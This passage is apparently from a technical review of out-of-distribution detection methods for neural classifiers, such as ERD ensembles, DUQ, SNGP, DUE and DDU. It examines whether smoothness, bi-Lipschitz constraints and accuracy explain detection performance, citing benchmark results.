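The distance ε can be very small. If the data need twice as many clusters and λ stays the same, the largest permitted ε is a quarter as large. Photographs of dogs vary in pose, colour and background, so they would probably need many clusters.

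The experiments also break the condition on wrong labels. With five classes, δ is at most 2/4, so ρ is at most 0.5/8, about 6%. In the half of CIFAR-10, about 11% of the images in the other four familiar classes have a wrong label, so at least one cluster must exceed the limit even if the photographs form perfect clusters. Țifrea and colleagues say their requirement of balanced clusters is stricter than the method needs in practice, and the limit on wrong labels seems to be too.

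The proof derives the transfer to new inputs from the assumption that the data are clustered, not from smoothness. It concludes that the labels are constant close to each cluster's centre, which is a local form of smoothness. It gives no reason to expect constant labels between clusters or far from all of them.

### Detection on the pool and on new inputs

The most direct test of step 2 of the smoothness argument compares detection on the pool, which the models saw during fine-tuning, with detection on new images from the same classes. If the models had only memorised the pool, they would do much better on it. Țifrea and colleagues ran this comparison with ensembles of five models. In the table, each of the first four datasets is split into familiar and novel classes:

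| Dataset | AUROC, pool | AUROC, new images | TNR@95, pool | TNR@95, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Mean, with three far-OOD pairs | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The disagreement carries over almost completely to new images. The three far-OOD pairs raise the means because their AUROCs are all 1.00, but the four split datasets show no loss on their own either. This is good evidence that models treat seen and unseen novel inputs alike when both come from the same classes and the pool contains thousands of novel inputs.

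ERD also detected novel classes better than ordinary ensembles did. The next table gives AUROC and then TNR@95 on new images, for ERD with three models and ordinary ensembles with five. The binary classifier is a simpler baseline that learns to separate the labelled set from the pool, also with early stopping:

| Split dataset | Ordinary ensemble | Binary classifier | ERD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.81 / 0.40 | 0.95 / 0.73 |
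| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 / 0.39 | 0.85 / 0.43 | 0.89 / 0.57 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.78 / 0.35 | 0.66 / 0.13 | 0.81 / 0.41 |

ERD has an advantage over ordinary ensembles because only ERD can learn from the pool. Comparing it with the binary classifier, which has access to the same pool, is a fairer test of whether disagreement helps. The binary classifier reached an AUROC of 1.00 on all three far-OOD pairs without using disagreement. On the split datasets, ERD's AUROC was 0.04 to 0.15 higher. Țifrea and colleagues suggest that methods which ignore class labels struggle when the familiar data contain many diverse classes. That fits the result on CIFAR-100, which had 50 familiar classes, but not the result on SVHN, where the gap was almost as large with only five.

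ERD beat ordinary ensembles by only 0.03 on CIFAR-100, and it failed on some medical data. On chest X-rays from the NIH collection, with some diseases familiar and others novel, its AUROC was 0.46, about the same as guessing. A large pretrained vision transformer reached only 0.54. Țifrea and colleagues evaluated the medical tasks on the pool itself, so the failure wasn't caused by poor transfer to new images. Fine-tuning didn't produce useful disagreement even on the novel X-rays the models had trained on.

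They did better on a second X-ray collection, with an AUROC of 0.77 for new diseases and 0.99 for corrupted images. Their average over the whole medical benchmark was 0.91, against 0.85 for the best earlier method, but this average mixes new diseases with corrupted images and images of other kinds. All the methods averaged much lower on new diseases alone, which are what the hospital needs to detect.

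Another experiment used a pool of ordinary photographs of the five novel CIFAR-10 classes, but tested on corrupted photographs of the same classes. The average AUROC was 0.93 for mild corruptions and 0.91 for severe ones, compared with 0.82 and 0.85 for ordinary ensembles. On the worst severe corruption, the method's AUROC was 0.86.

This is only weak evidence that the disagreement extends beyond the pool's distribution. The familiar test images were clean, so a detector that responded to corruption alone would also have separated them from the corrupted novel images. Ordinary ensembles, which had no pool to learn from, did slightly better on corrupted novel images than on clean ones. The pool and the test also contained the same novel classes, and the paper has no experiment in which, say, the pool contains dogs and the test contains ships.

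ERD can learn any consistent difference between the labelled set and the pool, including a harmless one. When the pool contained corrupted photographs of familiar classes, ERD detected severe corruptions with an average AUROC of 1.00. A hospital that replaced its X-ray machine might therefore get alarms for patients with well-known diseases.

### Whether smoothness explains the transfer

Ordinary generalisation is enough to explain why the disagreement carries over to new inputs, without the smoothness of accurate classifiers, which is the reason Țifrea and colleagues give. An input is OOD only relative to a training set, and fine-tuning adds the pool to the training set, so new dogs are in-distribution for the fine-tuned models, at least as inputs. The model that learned to call everything in the pool "cat" was in effect trained on the pool's dogs as extra cats, so it labels a new dog "cat"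 for the same reason that it labels a new cat "cat".

The transfer doesn't require a smooth model, since narrow spikes would barely change how often the ERD models disagree on new dogs. Smoothness may still partly explain why trained networks generalise, but then it matters for new dogs in the same way as for new cats, so the explanation needs no separate premise about novel inputs.

High accuracy on familiar inputs doesn't guarantee the transfer either. Țifrea and colleagues decide when to stop training by measuring accuracy on a validation set that contains no dogs, so they can't directly tell from it whether a model has memorised the pool's novel images or learned a general rule about dogs.

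The real models fitted the assigned label on the pool's novel images much sooner than on its familiar images, which suggests that they learned a rule. Memorising individual images might be expected to take about as long for both groups. This evidence isn't decisive, because the correct labels in the labelled set also slow the learning of wrong labels on familiar images. The nearly equal results on the pool and on new images are stronger evidence.

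The paper doesn't measure smoothness, whether through Lipschitz constants, slopes or invariance under altered inputs. To test the explanation, one could train ERD models that fit the pool equally well but differ in smoothness, then check whether the smoother ones predict their assigned labels more often on new dogs. The effect of smoothness is hard to infer from the existing results because early stopping changes how long the models train, how much noise they fit and probably how smooth they are together.

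ERD also shows that accurate classifiers don't have to agree with one another on novel inputs. Each model is taken from the point in training where its validation accuracy is highest, yet the models disagree almost as much as possible on nearly every far-OOD image. Step 2 is therefore plausible only as a claim about one model's consistency across samples. It would be false as a claim that different accurate models give a novel input the same label, since the detector relies on their disagreement to identify novel inputs.

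### Training for disagreement on other data

ERD needs examples of the novel classes in its pool. Other methods train models to disagree on other kinds of data, and some use no novel inputs. These methods are useful for the argument about smoothness because ordinary generalisation can't fully explain why disagreement transfers from one distribution to another.

Agree to Disagree is an earlier method that Rubinstein and colleagues build on. Its models learn the correct labels on familiar inputs and also receive a penalty for agreeing on a separate set of unlabelled OOD inputs. For two models, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities they give to the label that model 1 prefers. The penalty is

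−ln[p₁ · (1 − p₂) + p₂ · (1 − p₁)].

If both models give "cat" a probability of 90%, the bracket is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and the penalty is 1.71. If model 2's probability falls to 10%, the bracket rises to 0.82 and the penalty drops to 0.20. Unlike ERD, this method doesn't assign a label to each model, so the models can learn to disagree in different ways on different images.

Scalable Ensemble Diversification, Rubinstein and colleagues' own method, applies this penalty to the labelled training images instead of OOD inputs. It gives each image the weight

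(loss on the image) / (average loss in the batch)²,

so the models mostly disagree on images that the ensemble finds hard. An image with a loss of 2 has a weight of 2 when the average loss is 1, and a weight of 8 when the average has fallen to 0.5. The pressure to disagree therefore grows as the models become more accurate. Each batch uses only one random pair of models, which keeps the cost low.

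They tested ensembles of five models on ImageNet. For Agree to Disagree, the OOD inputs during training were drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar classes. The test images, from OpenImages-O and iNaturalist, were photographs of other classes. The table gives AUROC, and the accuracy is that of the ensemble behind the disagreement score:

| Ensemble | ImageNet accuracy | OpenImages-O, confidence | OpenImages-O, disagreement | iNaturalist, confidence | iNaturalist, disagreement |
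|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.5% | 0.911 | 0.589 | 0.958 | 0.592 |
| Ordinary, with varied training settings | 85.5% | 0.923 | 0.889 | 0.969 | 0.926 |
| Agree to Disagree | 85.2% | 0.916 | 0.939 | 0.966 | 0.971 |
| Scalable Ensemble Diversification | 82.9% | 0.915 | 0.941 | 0.960 | 0.977 |

Models that learned to disagree on drawings of familiar classes also disagreed on photographs of new classes. Their disagreement detected new classes much better than disagreement within an ordinary ensemble did. But the practical gain is small, because confidence already worked well. Agree to Disagree scored 0.016 higher on OpenImages-O and 0.002 higher on iNaturalist than the confidence of an ordinary ensemble with varied training settings.

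Training without OOD inputs made Scalable Ensemble Diversification about two percentage points less accurate than Agree to Disagree. A separate version, tuned to detect corrupted images, classified only 1.0% of ordinary images correctly, and its five models gave five different labels to almost every ordinary image. It still detected severely corrupted images with an AUROC of 0.894, because the models' probabilities differed even more on them. Good detection therefore doesn't require accurate models, but anyone who also needs labels would have to run a separate classifier.

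*Diversify and Conquer* (Kong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement when labels are scarce, with 5 to 25 per class in most of its experiments. It starts from an experiment in which models had the same labelled images and initial weights but different unlabelled images, half of them from unknown classes. Each model trained partly on its own confident guesses. The models mostly agreed on new images from known classes but often disagreed on images from unknown ones.

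This result shows that a model's treatment of novel inputs can depend heavily on which ones it has seen. All the models saw novel images from the same classes, but each reinforced its own early mistakes, so they ended up with different labels. ERD avoids this problem by giving all of a model's pool images the same label. A model can easily learn to label every novel image "cat" from any large sample, whereas its own predictions may follow accidental features of the sample.

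Kong and colleagues apply this observation in a single network with ten output layers, called heads. The heads share their features, and the training penalises any statistical dependence between their predictions on the unlabelled images. The agreement score for a pair of heads is e^(−distance), where the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If one head gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, and another gives 20% and 80%, the distance is 1.4 and the score is 0.25. Images with low average scores count as probable outliers and have less influence on the rest of the training.

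They measured balanced accuracy, the share of correct labels in each class averaged over all classes, with the unknown classes counted as one extra class. On CIFAR-100 with 50 known classes and 10 labels for each, ten heads reached 41.5% without the independence penalty and 54.9% with it. Without the penalty, heads that shared features and labels did not produce enough useful disagreement. The complete method reached 63.3%, compared with 56.6% for IOMatch, the strongest competing method overall. On CIFAR-10, it scored about four points lower than IOMatch.

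Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, use blurred copies of familiar images to create disagreement. Their spiking networks, whose units communicate by brief pulses, classify satellite images of land. They first checked which alterations make five separately trained networks disagree. Disagreement, measured by mutual information, rose from 0.023 on clean images to 0.288 under strong blur, which still preserves the rough layout of a scene.

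They then froze a trained network and attached five heads to it. During training, each image had a 30% chance of being blurred. The heads learned the correct labels on clean images and were rewarded for giving different probabilities on blurred ones. The heads add about 4% to the network's parameters, so three such networks with fifteen heads in total have fewer parameters than an ordinary ensemble of five networks.

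With the Spikformer architecture, the fifteen heads reached an AUROC of 0.971 on UCM, another collection of aerial images. The ordinary five-network ensemble reached 0.948, and fifteen heads without the reward for disagreement reached 0.951. These figures use the confidence of the averaged prediction. Mutual information, which measures disagreement more directly, gave 0.960 with the reward and 0.933 without it. Accuracy on familiar images was 98.3%, almost the same as for the ordinary ensemble. With ResNet19, the other architecture, the gain over the ordinary ensemble was only 0.003.

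The results were less consistent for OOD images that resembled the familiar classes. With ResNet19 and mutual information, the fifteen heads had about the same AUROC as the ordinary ensemble. But at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, they missed 39% of these near-OOD images, while the ordinary ensemble missed 31%.

Blurred farmland and sharp photographs from another collection come from different distributions, so the generalisation that explains ERD's transfer isn't enough here. Both kinds of image may produce weak or unusual internal features, and the heads may have learned to disagree on such features. Smoothness could matter, because heads that vary slowly with the features would treat a new image much like a blurred one with similar features. Anumasa and colleagues didn't test this explanation. It would fail for novel images with the same features as ordinary familiar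 ones, since the heads learned to agree on those features.

### Rare anomalies

Rare anomalies are the hardest case for ERD, because the pool may not contain any. If one X-ray in 10,000 shows a particular anomaly, a pool of 1,000 X-rays has about a 90% chance of containing no examples of it. Fine-tuning then doesn't train the models to disagree about it. All ERD models also start from the same pretrained weights, so they may well keep giving the anomaly the same label.

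A single anomaly in the pool probably wouldn't help much. The model can't easily distinguish one odd X-ray with the assigned label from a familiar X-ray with a wrong label, and early stopping is meant to keep it from memorising such exceptions. The proof doesn't cover this case, because it requires clusters of similar size and an isolated anomaly would form a cluster of one.

Detection is harder with a smaller pool. On the split CIFAR-10, ERD's AUROC fell from 0.93 with the full pool of 5,000 images to 0.87 with 500 familiar and 500 novel images, and its TNR@95 fell from 0.69 to 0.50. Țifrea and colleagues report that ERD works well across a broad range of proportions of novel images in the pool.

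False alarms are also more of a problem when novel inputs are rare, whatever the method. On the split CIFAR-10, ERD with five models catches 95% of novel inputs and raises false alarms on 30% of familiar ones. If 50 of 1,000 X-rays show a new disease, a detector with those rates flags about 48 of them and 285 others, so about one flagged X-ray in seven shows the disease. If only one X-ray in 10,000 shows the disease, a doctor would have to check about 3,000 false alarms to find it.

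Methods that need no novel examples, such as training on blurred images, seem better suited to anomalies, but someone still has to decide how strongly the models should disagree. Rubinstein and colleagues report the versions of their ensembles that did best on the OOD test collections, so their figures are probably somewhat optimistic. For a rare anomaly, there would be no such collection for choosing the best version.

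## Smoothness and novelty detection in a single network

Ensemble detectors need several networks, or at least several output layers, to produce disagreement. A single network takes less compute to run, but its confidence can't replace that disagreement. If two models assign opposite labels to a fox with high confidence, comparing them reveals the problem, but neither model's confidence does so alone. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that if an ensemble's averaged predictions are equally uncertain for two inputs, but its members disagree more about the first, then at least one member must be more confident about the first input than about the second.

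Several single-network detectors therefore use features instead of probabilities. A feature extractor h turns an input x into a list of numbers h(x), from which the last layer computes the logits. The detector flags an input if its features are far from those of the training data. Smoothness limits how fast the features can change as x changes.

### Feature collapse

A network can be smooth and still make such a detector useless. A constant function has a Lipschitz constant of 0, so it is as smooth as possible, but it gives a fox the same features as a cat. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) use this example to show that smoothness doesn't prevent feature collapse, in which a network maps novel inputs to the same features as familiar ones. A detector that uses only those features can't distinguish the novel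 inputs from the familiar ones.

Training won't produce a constant function, because a constant function can't separate cats from dogs, but it can favor a partial collapse. In another of their examples, inputs have two values, x₁ and x₂, which typically lie between −3 and 3. The label depends only on the sign of x₁, apart from some noise, so the best classifier ignores x₂. It therefore treats the input (1, 1000) like (1, 0), even though (1, 1000) is far outside the training data. This is a problem if x₂ is a medical measurement, because a doctor would want an alarm, but it is correct if x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet. The labels are the same in both cases, so the network can't learn from them which values matter for detecting novelty.

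Feature collapse is also a problem for ERD. If dogs and cats have the same features, a model can't label novel dogs "car" and familiar cats "cat" unless fine-tuning first separates them. Besides treating all dogs alike, the model must therefore treat them differently from familiar animals, and smoothness makes that harder when the two groups are close together.

### The bi-Lipschitz condition

The usual remedy is to limit how much the feature extractor may shrink distances as well as how much it may stretch them. A feature extractor is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive constants L₁ and L₂ such that

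L₁ · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

The upper bound is the ordinary Lipschitz condition. It makes the features smooth, so two nearly identical cat photographs have nearly identical features. The lower bound makes them sensitive, since different inputs must have different features. If L₁ is 0.5 and a fox photograph is 10 away from the nearest training image, its features are at least 5 away from those of every training image. A constant function satisfies the upper bound for any L₂ but fails the lower bound for every positive L₁.

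The lower bound can't hold for all possible images in a typical network. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and one of the networks below reduces it to 640 features. Any continuous function from all lists of 3,072 numbers to lists of 640 must give some different inputs the same features. The bound might still hold on a smaller set, such as realistic photographs, but nobody can check it on novel images before they arrive.

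The guarantee also has the weaknesses of pixel distance, so it can be stronger for a harmless change than for a new letter. In the earlier example, a shifted copy of a blocky C was 6.3 away from the original, while a blocky O was only 4.2 away. With L₁ at 0.5, the shifted C's features must be at least 3.2 away from the original's, but the O's may be as close as 2.1.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) are more optimistic in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. They argue that the two bounds together usually lead to features that preserve meaningful distances, because the upper bound suppresses meaningless changes in pixels and the lower bound keeps meaningful ones. But neither bound distinguishes meaningful changes from meaningless ones, so if the features do reflect meaning, much of that must come from the labels and the architecture.

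### DUQ: a penalty on slopes that are too small

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), the method of van Amersfoort and colleagues' 2020 paper, replaces the usual last layer with one centroid per class. The centroid e_c is a running average of the transformed features of training images in class c. The score for each class is

K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c · h(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²)),

where W_c is a learned matrix, n is the number of values in the centroid and σ sets the scale. The score is 1 at the centroid and falls towards 0 with distance. With σ = 0.1, as in their main experiments, an average squared difference of 0.01 per value gives a score of 0.61, and 0.04 gives 0.14. The network predicts the class with the highest score and flags the input if even that score is low.

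To prevent collapse, DUQ adds a penalty on the slope of the summed scores at the training inputs:

λ · (‖∇ₓ Σ K_c‖² − 1)².

The penalty is two-sided, meaning that it grows as the slope moves above or below 1. A constant function has a slope of 0, so its penalty is λ. A one-sided version would penalise only slopes above 1, so a constant function would have no penalty. On the two-moons data, DUQ with the one-sided penalty assigned high certainty to regions far from both crescents, as it did with no penalty. With the two-sided penalty, it assigned high certainty only near the data.

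When CIFAR-10 was the familiar data and house numbers were the novel data, DUQ had an AUROC of 0.927 with the penalty and 0.861 without it. An ordinary network reached 0.906 and an ensemble of five reached 0.933. The penalty lowered DUQ's accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. The penalty made much less difference to the AUROC when clothing was the familiar data and handwritten digits were the novel data. A light penalty raised it from 0.948 to 0.955, but the two heaviest lowered it to about 0.93.

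It isn't clear why the penalty works, and van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation speculative. The gradient of the summed score points in only one direction, so the score can have a slope of exactly 1 in that direction and, to a first approximation, stay constant along the 3,071 directions perpendicular to it in a CIFAR-10 image. In the example with two values, a network could satisfy the penalty by responding to x₁ alone and would still fail to detect that the input (1, 1000) is novel.

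DUQ saves computation only after training. With the penalty, one training pass through the CIFAR-10 data took 103 seconds, about as long as for an ensemble of five networks. On new images, DUQ was about four times faster than that ensemble.

### SNGP: limits on residual blocks

Liu and colleagues motivate the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) by showing that, if nothing is known about an unfamiliar input's label, giving every class the same probability is the safest choice against the worst case. If the input may or may not be familiar, the best prediction is an average of the classifier's prediction and this uniform one, weighted by how likely the input is to be familiar. Suppose a classifier gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, but the input has only a 20% chance of being familiar. The probability of "cat" should then be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58.

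An ordinary last layer can't make this correction, because its confidence depends on the distance from the decision boundary and not on the distance from the training data. SNGP uses a Gaussian process instead, a model that becomes less certain as an input moves away from its training examples. The similarity between two inputs is

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖h(x) − h(x′)‖² / 2),

which is 1 for identical features, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. In the simplest case, with one noise-free training example, the variance of the prediction is 1 − k². It is 0 at the example, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and almost 1 at a distance of 3. A high variance flattens the class probabilities. For detection, Liu and colleagues use the Dempster–Shafer score, which is high when all the logits are low.

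The Gaussian process measures distance between features, so SNGP also needs features that preserve distances between inputs. It obtains them from residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input x instead of replacing it. If g has a Lipschitz constant of at most α, the triangle inequality gives

(1 − α) · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖(x + g(x)) − (x′ + g(x′))‖ ≤ (1 + α) · ‖x − x′‖.

The correction can bring two inputs closer by at most α times their distance, so it can't make them coincide if α is below 1. Spectral normalisation enforces this limit. After each training step, it estimates the largest factor by which a weight matrix stretches any vector and scales the matrix down if that factor exceeds a chosen value.

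The guarantee weakens quickly over many blocks. With 12 blocks and α = 0.1, distances may shrink to 0.28 times their original size or grow to 3.1 times. With α = 0.5, the factors are 0.0002 and 130, so a network within those limits could map an image of a fox to almost the same point as an image of a cat.

Liu and colleagues tested the two parts of SNGP separately. All the networks in the table have residual connections. The image columns give the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), a summary of how many flagged inputs are really novel as the threshold varies. The last column gives AUROC for chatbot requests that fall outside the 150 kinds the chatbot can handle:

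| Network | CIFAR-10 familiar, CIFAR-100 novel | CIFAR-100 familiar, CIFAR-10 novel | Chatbot requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.835 | 0.745 | 0.897 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.859 | 0.745 | 0.922 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.887 | 0.746 | 0.941 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.905 | 0.801 | 0.969 |

An ensemble of ten networks reached 0.888 and 0.780 on the image tests. Spectral normalisation helped in all three tests when the last layer measured distances, but it did little or nothing on the harder image task when the last layer was an ordinary one. This is fairly good evidence that the constraint is useful, but it isn't evidence for smoothness in particular, because the same limit α sets both bounds. Lowering α makes the features smoother and also prevents them from collapsing.

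SNGP did less well when other groups ran it. Mukhoti and colleagues measured its AUROC with the same architecture. With CIFAR-10 as familiar data, SNGP scored 0.911 on CIFAR-100, against 0.894 for an ordinary network's entropy, but the two were about equal on images of house numbers. With CIFAR-100 as familiar data and Tiny ImageNet as novel data, SNGP scored 0.789 and the ordinary network 0.815.

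### DUE: constraints on a learned kernel

Deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE) also combines a constrained feature extractor with a Gaussian process. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) starts from a failure of earlier methods that trained the two parts together. Their training objective includes the logarithm of the determinant of the table of similarities between training inputs, and lower values are better. For two inputs with similarity k, the determinant is 1 − k², ignoring noise. Its logarithm is −0.01 when k is 0.1 and −3.9 when k is 0.99, so this part of the objective improves when the feature extractor pushes inputs together. In a two-dimensional test, an unconstrained extractor squeezed the whole plane onto a line and placed unrelated points on top of the training data.

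DUE uses residual connections and spectral normalisation to prevent this. It approximates the Gaussian process by summarising the training data in a few learned points, only ten for CIFAR-10. SNGP uses a different approximation, with the drawback that its uncertainty shrinks everywhere as the training set grows. In a test with a gap in the data, SNGP was very uncertain inside the gap after 1,000 examples. After a million examples, none of the new ones in the gap, SNGP was as certain there as on the data, while DUE remained uncertain.

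DUE's detection score is the entropy of its predicted probabilities. Its AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers was 0.958, compared with 0.932 for an ordinary network of the same type, 0.940 for SNGP and 0.967 for an ensemble of five. Removing the constraints lowered DUE's AUROC to 0.876 and that of a related method from 0.959 to 0.498, which is no better than guessing.

These drops are larger than the effect of the constraints alone, because the constrained models used a Wide ResNet and the unconstrained ones used VGG-19, an older architecture that lacks residual connections and differs in many other ways. The Wide ResNet was also about two percentage points more accurate.

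DUE isn't strictly bi-Lipschitz either because, according to its paper, the steps that reduce an image's resolution break the condition. Its limit on each layer was also 3, chosen as the lowest value that didn't noticeably reduce accuracy. The lower bound for residual blocks requires α below 1, so with this limit the theorem doesn't rule out collapse. If the constraint helped, it did so by changing what the network learned rather than by making it bi-Lipschitz.

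### DDU: the density of features

Mukhoti and colleagues asked whether these special output layers are necessary. Their method, deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), trains an ordinary classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation. Afterwards it fits one Gaussian distribution to the features of each class. If z = h(x), the density is

q(z) = Σ q(z | class c) · q(c),

where q(c) is the share of training images in class c. DDU flags an input if this density is low.

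Suppose each input has a single feature, with cats centred at 0 and dogs at 10, both with a standard deviation of 1 and equally common. The density is 0.2 at the centre of the cats, about 0.0000015 at 5, and about half that at 15. A classifier fitted to these two classes is undecided at 5 and almost certain of "dog" at 15, but DDU flags both points because their densities are low. The smudged digit from the earlier example has high entropy, but if the training data contain similar smudges, its density is also high, so DDU treats it as ambiguous rather than novel.

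On CIFAR-10, DDU detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.977 for an ensemble of five. Mukhoti and colleagues also tested which parts of the network mattered. The table includes the entropy of the same networks' predictions, all trained on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Spectral normalisation | House numbers, entropy | House numbers, density | CIFAR-100, entropy | CIFAR-100, density |
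|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | No | 0.858 | 0.893 | 0.825 | 0.866 |
| VGG-16 | Yes | 0.875 | 0.896 | 0.827 | 0.864 |
| Wide ResNet | No | 0.944 | 0.961 | 0.894 | 0.909 |
| Wide ResNet | Yes | 0.941 | 0.979 | 0.900 | 0.913 |

Spectral normalisation improved the Wide ResNet's density score by 0.018 on house numbers and 0.004 on CIFAR-100. Switching from VGG-16 to the Wide ResNet improved the score much more. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that sensitivity, which they attribute to residual connections, matters more than smoothness.

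The table supports only part of this conclusion. Smoothness clearly contributes little here, but the Wide ResNet's advantage may have little to do with sensitivity. Without spectral normalisation, the Wide ResNet beat VGG-16 on house numbers by 0.068 when the detector used density and by 0.086 when it used entropy. If residual connections helped mainly by keeping novel features away from familiar ones, one would expect the gain to be larger with density. The Wide ResNet may just be a better network, since it classified 96.0% of familiar images correctly, compared with 93.6% for VGG-16.

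Residual connections don't guarantee sensitivity on their own. If the correction g(x) equals −x, the block x + g(x) outputs zero for every input. Without a limit on g, residual connections only make collapse less likely at the start of training, when the corrections are usually small.

Spectral normalisation mattered more in one harder test, with CIFAR-100 as familiar data and Tiny ImageNet as novel data, where it raised the density score's AUROC from 0.781 to 0.831. The ordinary network's entropy already reached 0.815, so most of this gain only brought the density score level with entropy. On ImageNet-O, which contains photographs of other classes that tend to fool ImageNet classifiers, DDU with a ResNet-50 reached 0.594, clearly better than entropy's 0.507, but neither score is high enough to be much use.

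### Evidence against the constraints

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether these methods' uncertainty also predicts mistakes. They corrupted CIFAR-10 images with noise, blur and similar effects and measured how well each uncertainty score separated wrong predictions from right ones. An ordinary network's entropy had an AUROC of 0.782. SNGP reached 0.833, DUQ 0.773 and DDU 0.673, while an ensemble reached 0.850. On simulated driving scenes with changing light and rain, DDU's AUROC was 0.467, which means its uncertainty tended to be slightly higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones.

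Postels and colleagues still found the methods competitive at novelty detection, which is a different task. A car in the rain may have unusual features even though the network still recognises it. A density-based detector then flags the image, which counts as a mistake in this test but might be useful in another application.

Their second finding is more damaging to the idea behind the constraints. If detection works because the feature extractor is bi-Lipschitz, a stronger constraint should improve it, at least up to a point. They found no strong correlation between the strength of the constraint and either detection or the ability to predict mistakes. For DUQ on rotated digits, however, the correlation with predicting mistakes was −0.83, so a heavier penalty made the uncertainty less useful. They suspect the cause is the reliance on Euclidean distance, which means little for images.

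Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, compared networks with no constraint, with residual connections only, and with the full bi-Lipschitz constraint. They used DUE and NatPN, a density-based method. The full constraint reduced feature collapse, but residual connections accounted for most of the reduction. The full constraint also improved detection on simpler tasks such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they found no significant improvement on CIFAR-100 or Camelyon's tissue images.

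The constraint also made the networks less accurate on shifted images of familiar classes. One test used coloured digits after training on ordinary ones. A network that has to keep every difference between inputs also keeps the colour, so it can flag a red 7 as unusual but may misclassify it by basing the label on colour. A network that ignores colour avoids this error but can't detect that the 7 is red.

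Other choices mattered more. Before training DUE on CIFAR-100, Charpentier and colleagues pretrained its feature extractor on different data. The detection score is an average over five novel datasets, and higher is better:

| Pretraining | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 80.0 |
| 10% of CIFAR-100 | 63.9% | 72.4 |
| All of CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 81.7 |
| ImageNet | 82.4% | 90.2 |

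Pretraining on ImageNet raised the detection score by about 10 points without any change in the smoothness constraint. Part of this gain may come from familiarity, since STL10, one of the five novel datasets, consists of images taken from ImageNet.

### Whether accuracy predicts detection

In the pretraining table, accuracy and detection rise and fall together. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze and colleagues (2021) found more generally that networks with higher accuracy on the known classes also tended to be better at detecting unknown ones. If a better classifier were reliably a better detector, much of the work on special detectors would be unnecessary. That pattern would also explain why the Wide ResNet beat VGG-16 with every detection score.

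There are many exceptions. DUQ's penalty made the network one percentage point less accurate but raised its AUROC by 0.066. DUE was less accurate than an ordinary Wide ResNet (95.6% against 96.2%) but detected house numbers better. Fang and colleagues' ImageNet networks were almost equally accurate, yet one detector worked far better on some of them than on others.

The relationship can also depend on the score used to detect novelty. When Charpentier and colleagues replaced NatPN's ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 84.2%. Detection improved from 81.8 to 89.1 when based on feature density, but fell from 87.5 to 85.0 when based on the overall uncertainty of the prediction. With DUE, Swin, a more modern architecture, was 4.5 points more accurate than the ResNet-50 and detected novel images about equally well.

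A larger study by Krumpl and colleagues suggests that the relationship holds only up to a point. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) reports that the study covered 21 detectors and 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet with different recipes. Average AUROC rose with accuracy from adversarially trained networks to those trained with the original recipe. It then fell slightly for networks whose recipes raise accuracy further through strong regularisation, such as Mixup.

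Adversarial training makes a network's labels stable under small changes to the input, so by that measure the adversarially trained networks were probably the smoothest in the study. They were also among the worst at novelty detection. Their lower accuracy may be the cause, but the result at least shows that stability around familiar images doesn't make a network good at recognising unfamiliar ones.

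Accuracy and detection may be correlated because both improve when the features separate the familiar classes well. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report a finding by Harun and colleagues that stronger neural collapse, meaning tighter clusters of features within each class, helps detection but hurts accuracy on shifted data. Tight clusters leave more empty space in which a novel image can stand out, unless feature collapse causes the network to map that image into a cluster. A lower Lipschitz bound works against both kinds of collapse, which could be one reason why stronger constraints don't reliably improve detection.

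### Which detectors lead now

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 detection scores on networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and Tiny ImageNet. They sorted the novel datasets into near, middle and far by their distance from the training data in the features of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. For each setting they identified the group of scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the best one. No score led everywhere:

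| Novel data | VGG-13, trained from scratch | Pretrained vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy and highest logit; often NNGuide | No clear leader |
| Middle | CTM, fDBD and energy | Reconstruction error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD and NNGuide | pNML, Residual and ViM |

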